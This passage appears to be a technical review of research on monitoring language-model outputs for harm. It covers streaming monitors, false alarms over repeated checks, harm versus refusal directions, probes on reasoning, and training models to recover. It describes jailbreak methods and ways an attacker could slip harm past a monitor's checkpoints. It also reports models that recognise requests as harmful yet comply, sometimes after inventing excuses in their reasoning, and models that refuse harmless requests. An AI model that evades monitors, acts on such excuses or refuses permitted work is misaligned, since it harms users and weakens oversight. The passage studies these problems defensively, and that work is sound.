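| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.052 | 0.885 | 6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.379 | 0.685 | 55% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 65% |
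| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 71% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 72% |

If LAYA reached 90% of its final score with 30% of the answer visible, its AUPRC would be 0.635, which is only 64% of the way from its prompt-only score to its final score. Llama Guard is a more informative case because its prompt-only score is barely above the chance level of 0.036. It made about 87% of its total improvement with the first 30% of the answer visible.

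Cutting answers by percentage may also give the classifiers information that a live monitor wouldn't have. A 30% prefix of a long answer is longer than a 30% prefix of a short one, so the prefix's length indicates how long the full answer is. In the dataset that Li and colleagues built for their streaming monitor, answers to harmful prompts averaged 416 words when harmful and 163 when harmless. If Mishra and colleagues' answers follow the same pattern, a classifier could separate many of the prefixes by length alone. Cutting every answer after the same number of tokens would remove this information.

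The experiment could also understate how accurate early verdicts can be, because the classifiers were trained only on complete answers and the researchers chose each decision threshold on complete answers too. The threshold affects the precision and recall they report for short prefixes, but not AUPRC. Mishra and colleagues note that classifiers trained for early decisions might do better.

The researchers also list several limits. One language model labelled all the answers, including the test set, and people checked only 1,050 of them. The prompts were single questions, not longer conversations, and none of the seven models was a closed or frontier model. The researchers never ran a monitor that stops answers, so they can't say how many harmless answers it would interrupt or how much harmful text it would let through before stopping an answer.

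### Training a monitor on partial answers

Classifiers trained on complete answers wrongly flag harmless answers more often when they see only a fragment, and Li and colleagues found that this was worse for larger models. The table gives the share of harmless answers that each classifier flagged. The last column shows results for their Streaming Content Monitor, a separate model trained to judge answers as they arrive.

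| Base model | Judging complete answers | Judging every prefix | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4B | 3.1% | 9.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

These false alarm rates are high even though one alarm was not enough to flag an answer. The software required k alarms, and the researchers chose the best k from 1 to 10. For the two largest Qwen classifiers, the best k was 10, used with the highest score threshold they tried. A larger k might have reduced false alarms further.

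The monitor's training data, FineHarm, has about 29,000 prompt–answer pairs with a label for every token. Learning from token labels alone would teach the monitor about individual words, so Li and colleagues added a second scorer that judges the complete answer during training. A third part of the training objective penalises contradictions between the two. If the answer's score is c_hol and the highest token score is c_tok, the degree of agreement is

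P = 1 − c_hol + c_hol × c_tok,

and the penalty is −log P. Suppose the complete answer scores 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2. Then P is 0.28 and the penalty is 1.27. If one token scores 0.95, P rises to 0.955 and the penalty almost disappears. Without this term, the 7B monitor's macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 for harmful answers and the F1 for harmless ones, fell from 97.5% to 96.1%.

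Once trained, the monitor runs without the second scorer. It scores each token as it arrives and stops the answer at the fourth token flagged as harmful. All three sizes reached a macro-F1 above 0.95, and the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, or roughly 75 words.

The macro-F1 is based on the monitor's final verdict on each answer, and the monitor reads to the end if it never finds enough harmful tokens. The score therefore doesn't show that the verdict is 95% accurate at the 18% mark. The monitor stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%, so some took much longer than the average.

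The test answers were also cleaner than real ones, because the researchers kept a harmless answer only if a language model found no harmful sentence in it. This filter apparently reduced the number of harmless answers from 29,564 to 16,245. It would have removed a history essay that quotes propaganda, for example, and such answers are the most likely to cause false alarms.

### What an early verdict detects

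The first words of an answer often show only whether the model is complying. In the data from Mishra and colleagues, the judge labeled answers by whether they complied with a malicious intent. A malicious prompt followed by "Sure!" therefore gives a classifier much of the information it needs to predict the label, even though the answer contains nothing harmful yet. Early verdicts would probably be less accurate if the label depended on how much usable detail the answer gave.

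The model's own state can reveal its likely choice even earlier. *Prefix Probing* (2025) describes a detector that flags harmful prompts by comparing the probabilities a model gives to typical agreeing and refusing openings. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that internal states can predict behaviour, such as declining to answer, before the model writes anything. A model judging its own answer may therefore start with some of the information that an outside classifier gets from the first tenth of the answer. If so, its accuracy would start higher than the classifier's and improve less with the first few words.

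*NExT-Guard* compared when streaming guards raise an alarm with when harm begins. The researchers selected 300 answers whose unsafe parts were easy to locate. Annotators marked the tokens with explicitly risky content, and the first marked token counted as the start of the harm. Two guards trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and the 7B Streaming Content Monitor, tended to raise the alarm before that point. The researchers' own guard, which tracks features in a guard model's activations and needs no token labels, matched the annotators' timing more closely.

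The paper attributes the early alarms to overreacting to keywords. Some could also have been correct predictions, since all 300 answers did become harmful. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing harmless answers with similar openings. For Qwen3Guard, however, an early alarm is a mistake even if the answer later becomes harmful, because its training labels mark where the text itself becomes unsafe.

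The comparison is also between overall distributions of positions, so a guard could match the annotators' distribution while flagging some answers too early and others too late.

Separate evidence supports the keyword explanation. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed prompts to guard models from left to right and recorded the probability of "unsafe" at each step. With variants of a request about "credit card details", the probability jumped when that phrase appeared, and moving the phrase could reverse the verdict. These were prompts, but an answer could cause the same error. A guard might react to "credit card details" in an opening sentence before it is clear whether the answer will explain how to steal them or protect them.

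### False alarms over repeated checks

A judge that reacts to keywords will sometimes flag harmless answers, and each further check is another chance to do so. On complete answers, the precision and recall that Mishra and colleagues report for Llama Guard imply a false alarm rate of about 1.1%. Suppose a judge has a rate of 1% at every check and looks at a 512-token answer every 32 tokens, which makes 16 checks. If its errors are independent, the share of harmless answers it flags at least once is

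1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 14.9%.

If 3.66% of answers are harmful and the judge catches 95% of them, the results for 10,000 answers are:

| | One check | 16 independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught | 348 | 348 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 96 | 1,431 |
| Precision | 78% | 20% |

Sixteen checks per answer would probably catch more harmful answers than one, but even catching all 366 would leave precision at about 20%. To keep the false alarm rate at 1% per answer, the judge would need a rate of about 0.06% per check.

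Real checks aren't independent, because each one rereads most of the text from the one before. A judge that wrongly flags a chemistry lesson after 64 tokens will probably flag it again after 96, but the answer has already stopped by then. A judge that passes the first half of the lesson is also likely to pass the rest. What matters at each check is the rate of new false alarms among answers that have passed so far. If this rate is 1% at the first check and 0.3% at each of the other 15, the total is

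1 − 0.99 × 0.997¹⁵ = 5.4%.

If the later checks only ever repeated the first verdict, the total would stay at 1%.

Statisticians face the same problem when they test data repeatedly as it comes in. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulates a school trial in which researchers test the results so far 100 times, with a 5% risk of a false positive each time. If the tests were independent, about 99.4% of trials without a real effect would produce at least one false positive. The simulated rate was 37.6%, because each test reused the earlier data. Methods designed for continuous monitoring kept it near 2%. The figures for a harm judge would differ, since they depend on how closely its successive verdicts are related.

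In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors that read a model's activations on answers the same model wrote. They built one, also called TRACE, and rebuilt the other, Kelp, from its published description. Kelp also appeared in the SingProbe comparison. The table compares the false alarm rate when a detector gives one verdict on the complete answer with the rate when an alarm at any token counts. The test answers come from WildGuard and S-Eval.

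| Model and test set | Kelp, complete answer | Kelp, any token | TRACE, complete answer | TRACE, any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 2.6% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 9.2% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildGuard | 3.0% | 8.4% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, S-Eval | 7.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| InternLM3-8B, WildGuard | 3.7% | 6.7% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| InternLM3-8B, S-Eval | 3.6% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 4.2% |

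Kelp's rate rises in every row, nearly tripling in the row with the largest increase. If its errors were independent, a 2.6% error rate per token would lead it to flag nearly every harmless answer of a few hundred tokens, so its errors must be strongly correlated.

TRACE largely avoids the increase because its training takes the repeated chances into account. It gives each token a risk q and combines the risks so far into

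R(t) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_t).

Training pushes R(t) at the end of the answer towards 1 for harmful answers and towards 0 for harmless ones. The detector raises an alarm when R(t) reaches 0.5. A harmless answer of 500 tokens stays below 0.5 only if the risk per token averages less than about 0.14%, so the network has to learn very low values for ordinary text. The detector classifies the complete answer using a separate output, which is why the any-token rate can be lower.

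Long answers remain a problem for both detectors. On S-Eval, most of their false alarms were on the longest fifth of the harmless answers. This is probably partly because longer answers give the detectors more chances to make an error, but a long harmless answer is also more likely than a short refusal to discuss the dangerous subject in detail.

An operator can account for repeated checks more directly by setting the threshold from the most suspicious score in each harmless answer. Schirmer and colleagues' rule has this effect because it limits the share of harmless answers flagged at least once.

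### How often to check

Phan and colleagues tested how often a model should check itself. They ran Progressive Self-Reflection with checks every 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens and with several limits on the number of checks. They measured the attack success rate on HEx-PHI and the time the model took to summarise 100 harmless chats. Checking every 16 tokens best balanced safety and speed. They suggest that long intervals let the model skip critical parts of an answer, while very short ones make it too slow.

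This comparison doesn't account for false alarms on harmless answers that resemble harmful ones. The next table shows how much they could matter for a 512-token answer, again assuming a 1% false alarm rate and independent checks.

| Interval | Checks | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 512 | 99.4% |
| 4 tokens | 128 | 72.4% |
| 16 tokens | 32 | 27.5% |
| 64 tokens | 8 | 7.7% |
| 256 tokens | 2 | 2.0% |

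Correlation would reduce all of these figures, probably the top ones most, because a judge that reads one more token has almost the same evidence as before. Even so, an operator who cares about false alarms might prefer an interval longer than 16 tokens.

The best interval also depends on where in the answer the harm appears. The HEx-PHI attacks include a harmful prefill, so there is already harmful text for an early check to detect. An interval of 256 would do poorly on such a test, because the model could write 256 tokens before the first check. If the harm usually came after several paragraphs, frequent checks at the start would add computation and false alarms but catch little.

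If the number of checks is limited, checking at short intervals can leave most of a long answer unchecked. For example, 128 checks at an interval of one token cover only the first 128 tokens.

### Harm that comes late or only from the whole

One prompt in Li and colleagues' dataset asks a model to sort four numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to hack into someone's email and suggest a healthy breakfast. The model sorts the numbers, writes the poem and says that it doesn't recommend hacking, but then gives the steps anyway. A detector that reports no harm is correct until those steps appear. Through the end of the poem, a forecaster has evidence that harm may follow only if it can see the prompt.

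Li and colleagues found that the words they labelled harmful in FineHarm were spread roughly evenly through the answers, so the first 75 words of an average harmful answer to a harmful prompt would contain about 25 of them. This helps explain how the monitor could stop so many answers early, and suggests that it would take longer on answers whose harmful words come at the end.

Mishra and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows how the monitor works could ask for a harmless introduction or push the harmful part past a checkpoint. Checks that stop after the first third of an answer would miss harm that appears later. The researchers suggest keeping a prompt filter for the most severe kinds of harm and holding back the opening tokens until the first check. Holding back those tokens prevents early harm from reaching the user but doesn't stop later harm.

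Some answers are harmful only as a whole. A person's workplace, gym and usual route home may each be harmless to mention, but together they could help a stalker. The harm doesn't start at any one sentence, so a judge that scores each new sentence separately could pass all of them. Cumulative scores like TRACE's can add up weak signals, but this also makes them prone to flagging long harmless answers.

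The existing tests provide little evidence about these cases. Li and colleagues kept a harmful answer only if at least one of its sentences was harmful on its own, and the annotators for *NExT-Guard* worked with answers whose unsafe part was easy to find.

### The missing curve for self-judgement

No published study seems to measure how accurately a model judges its own answers at successive lengths, using a label for each prefix. Garg and colleagues come close, because their detectors use the activations of the model that wrote the text. They set each detector's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate on validation answers, then plotted the share of harmful answers it had caught by each point in the answer.

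The timing of alarms varied greatly between detectors. On InternLM3's WildGuard answers, Kelp and TRACE caught almost the same share of harmful answers, but Kelp's median alarm came after 3.7% of the answer and TRACE's after 27.9%. On S-Eval the order reversed, with medians of 13.7% for Kelp and 8.3% for TRACE. Both detectors read the same layer of the same model, so the timing of an alarm depends heavily on how the detector was built and trained, and doesn't directly measure when the model's activations first contain evidence of harm.

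The plots also omit false alarms at each point, so they don't show how accurate the detectors were after, say, a tenth of the answer. The labels apply to complete answers, and Garg and colleagues caution that an alarm does not show where harmful content begins.

Their analysis of Qwen3-8B's WildGuard answers gives some idea of what triggers the alarms. TRACE sorts activations into 800 recurring patterns, and another language model tried to name each pattern and label it harmful, benign or neutral. Patterns labelled harmful made up 6.0% of the sequence leading to a correct alarm, 5.0% of the sequence leading to a false alarm, and 0.2% of the sequence in harmless answers that raised no alarm. The false alarms often involved instructional, educational or fictional writing, which also appeared in harmful answers, so the detector may be reacting partly to the form of an answer. About three-quarters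 of the patterns before an alarm had no agreed name, so this explanation is incomplete.

The evidence for prompted self-checks is even less direct. Phan and colleagues report attack success rates that combine the effect of more text with that of more checks, and they plot harm probabilities without separating short prefixes from long ones.

A model may not always judge its own answer better as more of it is written. The disclaimer that Zhao and colleagues used became improbable again by the end of a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless answers were easier to tell apart at an inserted header when the answers were longer, but harder to tell apart at the last written token. Accuracy could therefore rise or fall with length, depending on how the verdict is obtained.

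Researchers could measure how accuracy changes by stopping a model's answers at fixed token counts and asking the model at each stop whether the text is harmful. Each prefix would need one label for the harm it already contains and another for how the answer ends. A model that calls the ocean poem harmless would match the first label but not the second.

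## Why recognising harm does not make a model stop

A model can correctly classify a request as harmful and still answer it. *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens using 500 harmful requests disguised with ReNeLLM, an attack that rewords a request and hides it inside another task. Seven models judged whether each request was harmful and, separately, responded to it. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct identified 100% of the requests as harmful but resisted only 21% of them when responding.

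Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, found that smaller models show similar gaps between identifying harmful requests and resisting them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identified 100% of a set of requests disguised with DeepInception, which wraps requests in layers of fiction, but resisted 34%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified 84% of a set of ReNeLLM requests but resisted 8%.

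In both tests, the model judges the request rather than its own prefix. A model could recognise that a disguised request is harmful and still miss the harm in the program or story it writes in response. The test question also prompts the model to look for harm, while the attack gives it some other task. Every request was harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would also have scored 100%.

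The size of the gap is also uncertain. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, DeepInception succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 66% of the time, but in the SDGO experiments it succeeded only 2% of the time. Scoring may explain some of this difference, because SDGO used a GPT-based judge, while *Why Not Act on What You Know?* counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. But GPT-4o also rated the DeepInception answers in that paper as fairly harmful, averaging 3.68 out of 5, so the attack prompts probably differed as well.

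Some harmful answers do follow a failure to recognise harm. For two smaller models under four attacks, the totals that Ding and colleagues report for SDGO imply roughly this breakdown before any training:

| Verdict on the request | Answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 51% | 13% |
| Harmful | Harmful | 21% | 62% |
| Harmless | Safe | 15% | 6% |
| Harmless | Harmful | 13% | 19% |

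Llama gave a harmful answer in 34 of every 100 cases, and in 13 of those 34 it wrongly called the request harmless. Qwen gave a harmful answer in 81 of every 100 cases and made the same mistake in 19 of them. If these models had acted on every correct verdict, they would have avoided most of the harmful answers, but far from all.

### Making models act on their verdicts

SAGE, the method in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, adds a prompt before the user's request. It instructs the model to check whether the content is harmful, then whether an innocent-looking task contains something harmful, and to refuse or answer accordingly. With SAGE, the average success rate of seven attacks fell from 57% to 1% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 67% to 1% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 74% to 5% for Gemma 2 9B.

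Ding and colleagues also tested the check by Phute and colleagues, in which the model judges its finished answer. With this check, average attack success rates were 7%, 29% and 25%. On CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, 82% of attacks on Qwen and 86% of those on Gemma got through. Judging the request before answering seems to work better, though the comparison is not quite fair. The scoring counts a harmless answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, even though a check on finished answers should approve it.

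SDGO changes the model itself through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards some outputs and penalises others. The model writes eight answers to each request, then judges the request and every answer. Its own verdicts set the reward:

| Verdict on the request | Verdict on the answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | +1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 |
| Harmless | Safe | +0.5 |
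| Harmless | Harmful | −0.5 |

If the model judges a safe answer inappropriate to the request, the reward becomes negative, which discourages needless refusals and irrelevant replies. The training therefore relies on the model's judgement of its own finished answers. A model that judges its own text leniently could reward itself for a harmful answer.

That doesn't seem to have happened often. The outside judge found that 34% of attacks on Llama and 81% of attacks on Qwen succeeded before training, and none did afterwards. This was an easy test because the training had used the same four kinds of attack, but Ding and colleagues report that the protection extended to unfamiliar attacks.

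SDGO is meant to bring a model's answers into line with its own verdicts on which requests are harmful, but the verdicts changed as well. The published totals imply that Llama recognised about 72% of the harmful requests before training and all of them afterwards, while Qwen went from about 75% to 99%. All of these requests were harmful, so the models may have become better at judging harm or just more likely to call any request harmful. Llama reached the same perfect scores without training when its prompt contained examples of refusals.

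### Harm and refusal as separate directions

Researchers have looked inside models for the point where recognising harm fails to lead to refusal. They often describe a concept as a *direction*, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. To find a harm direction, they usually average the hidden states for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. A refusal direction is the average for requests the model refuses minus the average for requests it answers.

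To compare two directions, a and b, researchers compute their cosine:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖),

where a·b multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, or orthogonal, and −1 means they are opposite. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0.

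Two studies from 2026 found that the directions representing harm and refusal inside a model have a cosine close to 0. It would be close to 1 if the two were a single concept. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports cosines no larger than 0.10 (an angle of at least about 84 degrees) at any layer of Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports 0.16 (about 81 degrees) for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. These values are still larger than chance would usually produce, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size.

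The result depends on how researchers build the directions. Reblitz-Richardson also measured a cosine of 0.977 between the harm and refusal directions on GPT-OSS-20B when the two were built from overlapping sets of examples. Within the model's reasoning, where the sets overlapped less, the cosine was 0.49. Refusal may not be a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine of only about 0.10 between the direction for refusals of harmless requests and the usual refusal direction.

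Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence that it represents harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the 2025 paper that first reported the distinction, describes adding the direction for each concept to a model's hidden states. Adding the harm direction could make the model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing whether it judged the instruction harmful.

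A similar separation appears outside safety. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) examined unanswerable questions, which models often answer anyway. Across 11 models, the direction for recognising such questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.087 with the safety-refusal direction. Recognising a reason not to answer may therefore fail to trigger a refusal even when the reason is unrelated to harm.

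### Separate does not mean unconnected

Two orthogonal directions can still be causally linked, because a later layer can take one as input and output the other. Kompella and Mahajan found such a link in Sarvam-30B. For harmful requests in Indian languages that the model had previously answered, they added the harm direction to a middle layer as the model generated each token. The model then refused 65% of these requests, compared with 4% of harmless requests under the same treatment. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

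Adding the harm direction for only one token had no such effect. The change faded within a few layers and never reached the output. In this model, recognising harm apparently leads to a refusal only if the recognition persists while the model writes.

The attention component in the last layer also seemed to suppress refusals. When Kompella and Mahajan halved its output, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only one of 35 harmless requests. The model became about 9% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity.

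They conclude that the model's weaker safety in Indian languages is not caused by a failure to detect harm, because the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. But cosine similarity ignores length, and the English harm direction was at least 50% longer than any of the others, so harmful and harmless requests were further apart in English. Weaker recognition could therefore explain some of the missing refusals, and the success of strengthening the harm signal fits that explanation.

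### The harm signal during an answer

Most of the evidence so far concerns how models represent requests. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for harm and refusal directions in the answers themselves, which is closer to judging a prefix. They averaged hidden states over the first 32 tokens of answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The harm direction was the average for harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones, and the refusal direction was the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers.

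In successful jailbreaks with PAIR, an attack that rewords a request until it works, the harm signal stayed low while Llama read the prompt. It rose to about the level seen with openly harmful requests once Llama was writing the harmful answer. When CodeAttack succeeded, the signal was weak in the prompt and only moderate in the answer.

Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it, even if it missed the harm in the request. But their harmful examples came from AdvBench and their harmless ones from ordinary chats, so the harm direction may partly reflect dangerous subjects rather than harmfulness. The plots also use the position in the answer where each attack's signals were strongest, so they don't show that the signal lasted throughout the answer.

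In these attacks, the refusal signal rose along with the harm signal, but the model kept answering. Chua and colleagues think the refusal signal came too late to change the course that the prompt had set. The direction used to measure it may instead reflect how refusals differ from other text and have little to do with the decision to refuse.

The cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions depends on the layer as well as on the examples. The directions were nearly orthogonal in layer 27 of Llama's 32 layers but closely aligned in layer 12.

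HARC trains a model to activate the two directions together. For a harmful request or answer, the training penalty is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosines between the hidden state and each direction, and m is a target value. Suppose m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1. The harm term is zero and the refusal term is 0.4, so training pushes the hidden state towards refusal. For harmless text, the penalty discourages both signals. The training also includes ordinary examples of refusals.

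The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The attack figures are averages over four attacks, and the last two columns give the share of harmless prompts in XSTest that each model refused.

| Version | Llama: attack success | Qwen: attack success | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 63.2% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 25.7% | 23.9% | 33.9% |
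| HARC | 9.2% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 2.6% |

HARC made the models refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, so it did more than make them generally cautious. It helped least with CodeAttack, whose success rate fell only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 42% to 34% on Qwen. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the weak harm signal, which limits what the training can do. The smaller effect is consistent with a link between recognising harm and the refusals that HARC produces.

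The results provide less evidence about recognition during the answer, because versions trained only on the prompt or only on the answer reduced attack success about as much as the full method. Combining the two kinds of training mainly reduced refusals of harmless requests.

### Forecasting from unfinished reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a monitor can read it and try to predict whether the answer will be harmful. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested this on models trained to reason about maths and science but given no further safety training.

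In the experiment, the models were given harmful requests. Their reasoning was cut after every sentence, and they answered from each cut. A judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and a linear probe was used to predict that label from the hidden state at the last token of the reasoning. The task is on-policy forecasting, except that the prefix consists of reasoning and the answer hasn't started.

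The main comparison used s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on 1,000 reasoning examples. The scores are F1 for identifying the safe answers, which were the minority, on three sets of harmful requests:

| Method | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the reasoning | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harm classifier reading the reasoning | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
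| ModernBERT trained on the reasoning | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Random guessing | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |

People found the task difficult as well. Seven computer science graduate students made predictions for 60 examples. The average F1 was 52 for those who had first received 100 labelled examples and 57 for those who had not. In interviews, some said they had relied on cues such as the length of the reasoning or the word "illegal", which turned out to be unreliable. GPT-4.1 also did worse than the probe on these 60 examples, even with the same 100 labelled examples in its prompt.

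In one example, the s1.1 model wrote that a harmful request was illegal and that it shouldn't respond, then provided the instructions anyway. A judge would conclude that the model had recognised the problem, but predicting a refusal on that basis would be wrong.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because GPT-4.1-nano was not trained on this model's answers and the harm classifiers classified the reasoning as harmful or not, which is a different task. The fairest comparison is with ModernBERT, a text classifier trained on the same labels, which scored within nine points of the probe on HarmBench.

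The probe's lead was also less consistent for two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs). The probe had the highest F1 for both, at 56.3 and 58.0. But when Chan and colleagues measured AUPRC, the best text classifier scored slightly higher than the probe for one model (53.2 against 52.7) and clearly higher for the other (61.1 against 54.2).

To test how well a probe could forecast earlier, the researchers let s1.1-7B reason for up to 4,000 tokens, or about 240 sentences. After 30 to 40 sentences, the probe predicted the answer the model would give 50 sentences later with an F1 of about 50 to 60. With five sentences or fewer, the F1 for predictions that far ahead was 35 to 40. Probes trained only on complete reasoning did better on partial reasoning than probes trained for that purpose, which suggests that the model often decides early whether to comply or refuse.

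In another test, the probes trained on complete reasoning had an F1 of about 50 before the model had written any reasoning, and between 75 and 80 by the end. Early forecasts are therefore based partly on the request.

These forecasts do not require the model to judge harm. Every request was harmful, so the label depended only on whether the model complied, and the probe could succeed by detecting signs that it would. If the model represents harm and refusal separately, a probe for refusal could predict compliance well even if a probe for harm predicted it poorly. Chan and colleagues also did not measure false alarms on harmless requests.

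### Reasoning past an objection

A model's reasoning sometimes shows how it gets from an objection to a harmful answer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes reasoning models that persuade themselves to comply with harmful requests, even though the user has not tried to trick them. A model may first note that a request is illegal, then assume that the user is a researcher or that the question is hypothetical.

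The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests in StrongReject before additional training on subjects such as maths and code, and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to find sentences in which the model made excuses for a request. Such sentences preceded about 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so many of the failures need another explanation.

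The models could still recognise the requests as harmful. When asked directly, they classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe. In more than 85% of the cases with excuses, the models identified the request as harmful or illegal in their reasoning.

But recognition could weaken as the reasoning continued. Yong and Bach tracked two directions inside s1.1-7B, one for perceived harmfulness and one for compliance. After a sentence with an excuse, the harm score fell by 2.9 on average and the compliance score rose by 3.1. To check that the excuse was responsible, they regenerated the sentence until it had no excuse. After the replacement sentences, the harm score changed by only 0.1 and the compliance score by −0.2.

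After an excuse, strengthening the harm signal made the model refuse more often, which supports the idea that weakened recognition of harm contributed to the harmful answers. The model apparently became less inclined to treat the request as harmful and more inclined to help at the same time, rather than holding a steady judgment and ignoring it.

This makes the timing of a prompted self-check important. A check before the excuse might catch the request, but a later check would also cover the excuse, which could add to any leniency the model already shows towards its own text. Yong and Bach did not test checks at different points in the output, but their measurements suggest that more text can make a verdict worse.

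Yong and Bach greatly reduced the problem by adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1-7B. The resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests, though about 37% of its safe outputs still contained excuses. The compliance signal had fallen, so the training seems to have changed how readily the model acted on its excuses more than whether it made them.

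### Training models to recover

Any-Depth Alignment restored refusals after long harmful prefills by opening a new turn. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, instead train a reasoning model to change course within its reasoning:

1. The model reasons about a request while a separate streaming guard, from the Qwen3Guard family, checks each token.
2. If the guard flags two tokens in a row, the software cuts the reasoning at the first flagged token and stores it.
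3. The model later receives the request and the stored reasoning, and writes several continuations.
4. Each continuation earns a reward of 1 if it ends in a safe answer and 0 otherwise. If the request is harmless, a refusal also earns 0.

The outside guard marks where the reasoning became unsafe, so the model never has to judge its own text. But the guard makes many mistakes. On 2,935 pieces of reasoning labelled by GPT-4o, 94.2% of its flags were correct. Nearly nine in ten pieces were unsafe, however, so even random flags would usually have been correct. The published counts imply that the guard missed about 35% of the unsafe pieces and flagged about 30% of the safe ones.

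Zhang and colleagues tested recovery by starting each model's reasoning with unsafe text of different lengths. The table shows the share of cases that ended in a safe answer before and after training. The first two models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Length of unsafe start | Qwen 7B: before | Qwen 7B: after | Llama 8B: before | Llama 8B: after | Qwen3-8B: before | Qwen3-8B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
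| 50 tokens | 13.7% | 74.8% | 17.9% | 82.1% | 7.5% | 87.7% |
| 100 tokens | 16.8% | 64.9% | 15.4% | 77.2% | 4.7% | 87.7% |
| 250 tokens | 11.5% | 55.0% | 10.6% | 76.4% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| 500 tokens | 8.4% | 45.0% | 9.8% | 65.0% | 6.6% | 83.0% |
| 750 tokens | 9.2% | 44.3% | 15.4% | 62.6% | 7.5% | 84.9% |
| All of the reasoning | 8.4% | 39.7% | 13.0% | 63.4% | 2.8% | 81.1% |

Recovery improved greatly at every length. It was still harder for the two distilled models when the unsafe start was longer, but Qwen3-8B recovered more than 80% of the time even when unsafe text made up all of its reasoning. Longer unsafe text gave the models more evidence of harm but didn't make recovery easier. It may also have made them more likely to keep answering.

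Zhang and colleagues describe the unsafe starts as the model's own. The percentages are consistent with testing each of the three models on the same starts before and after training (131, 123 and 106 starts respectively), so the models probably wrote them before training. If so, the starts differed slightly from what the trained models would write, and those models might recover less easily from their own unsafe reasoning.

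Practice at recovering accounts for much, but not all, of the gain. The researchers also trained the models on ordinary requests, using the same reinforcement learning method but without the unsafe starts. With 50 unsafe tokens, these versions gave safe answers in 31.3%, 52.8% and 56.6% of cases. With all of the unsafe reasoning, the rates fell to 11.5%, 22.0% and 40.6%.

These results do not show whether the models became better at judging their reasoning or more likely to act on judgements they could already make. The reward depends only on the final answer, and the researchers did not compare the models' verdicts on the same text before and after training. A model could also recover by looking at the request again and ignoring its reasoning.

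For plainly harmful requests, training seems more likely to have strengthened the models' habit of acting on their judgement than to have improved the judgement itself. When Yong and Bach asked other reasoning models to classify such requests, the models already got nearly all of them right, which left little room for improvement. The trained models also rarely refused harmless requests, complying with 96.4% to 98.4% of those in XSTest, compared with 91.2% to 98.8% before training.

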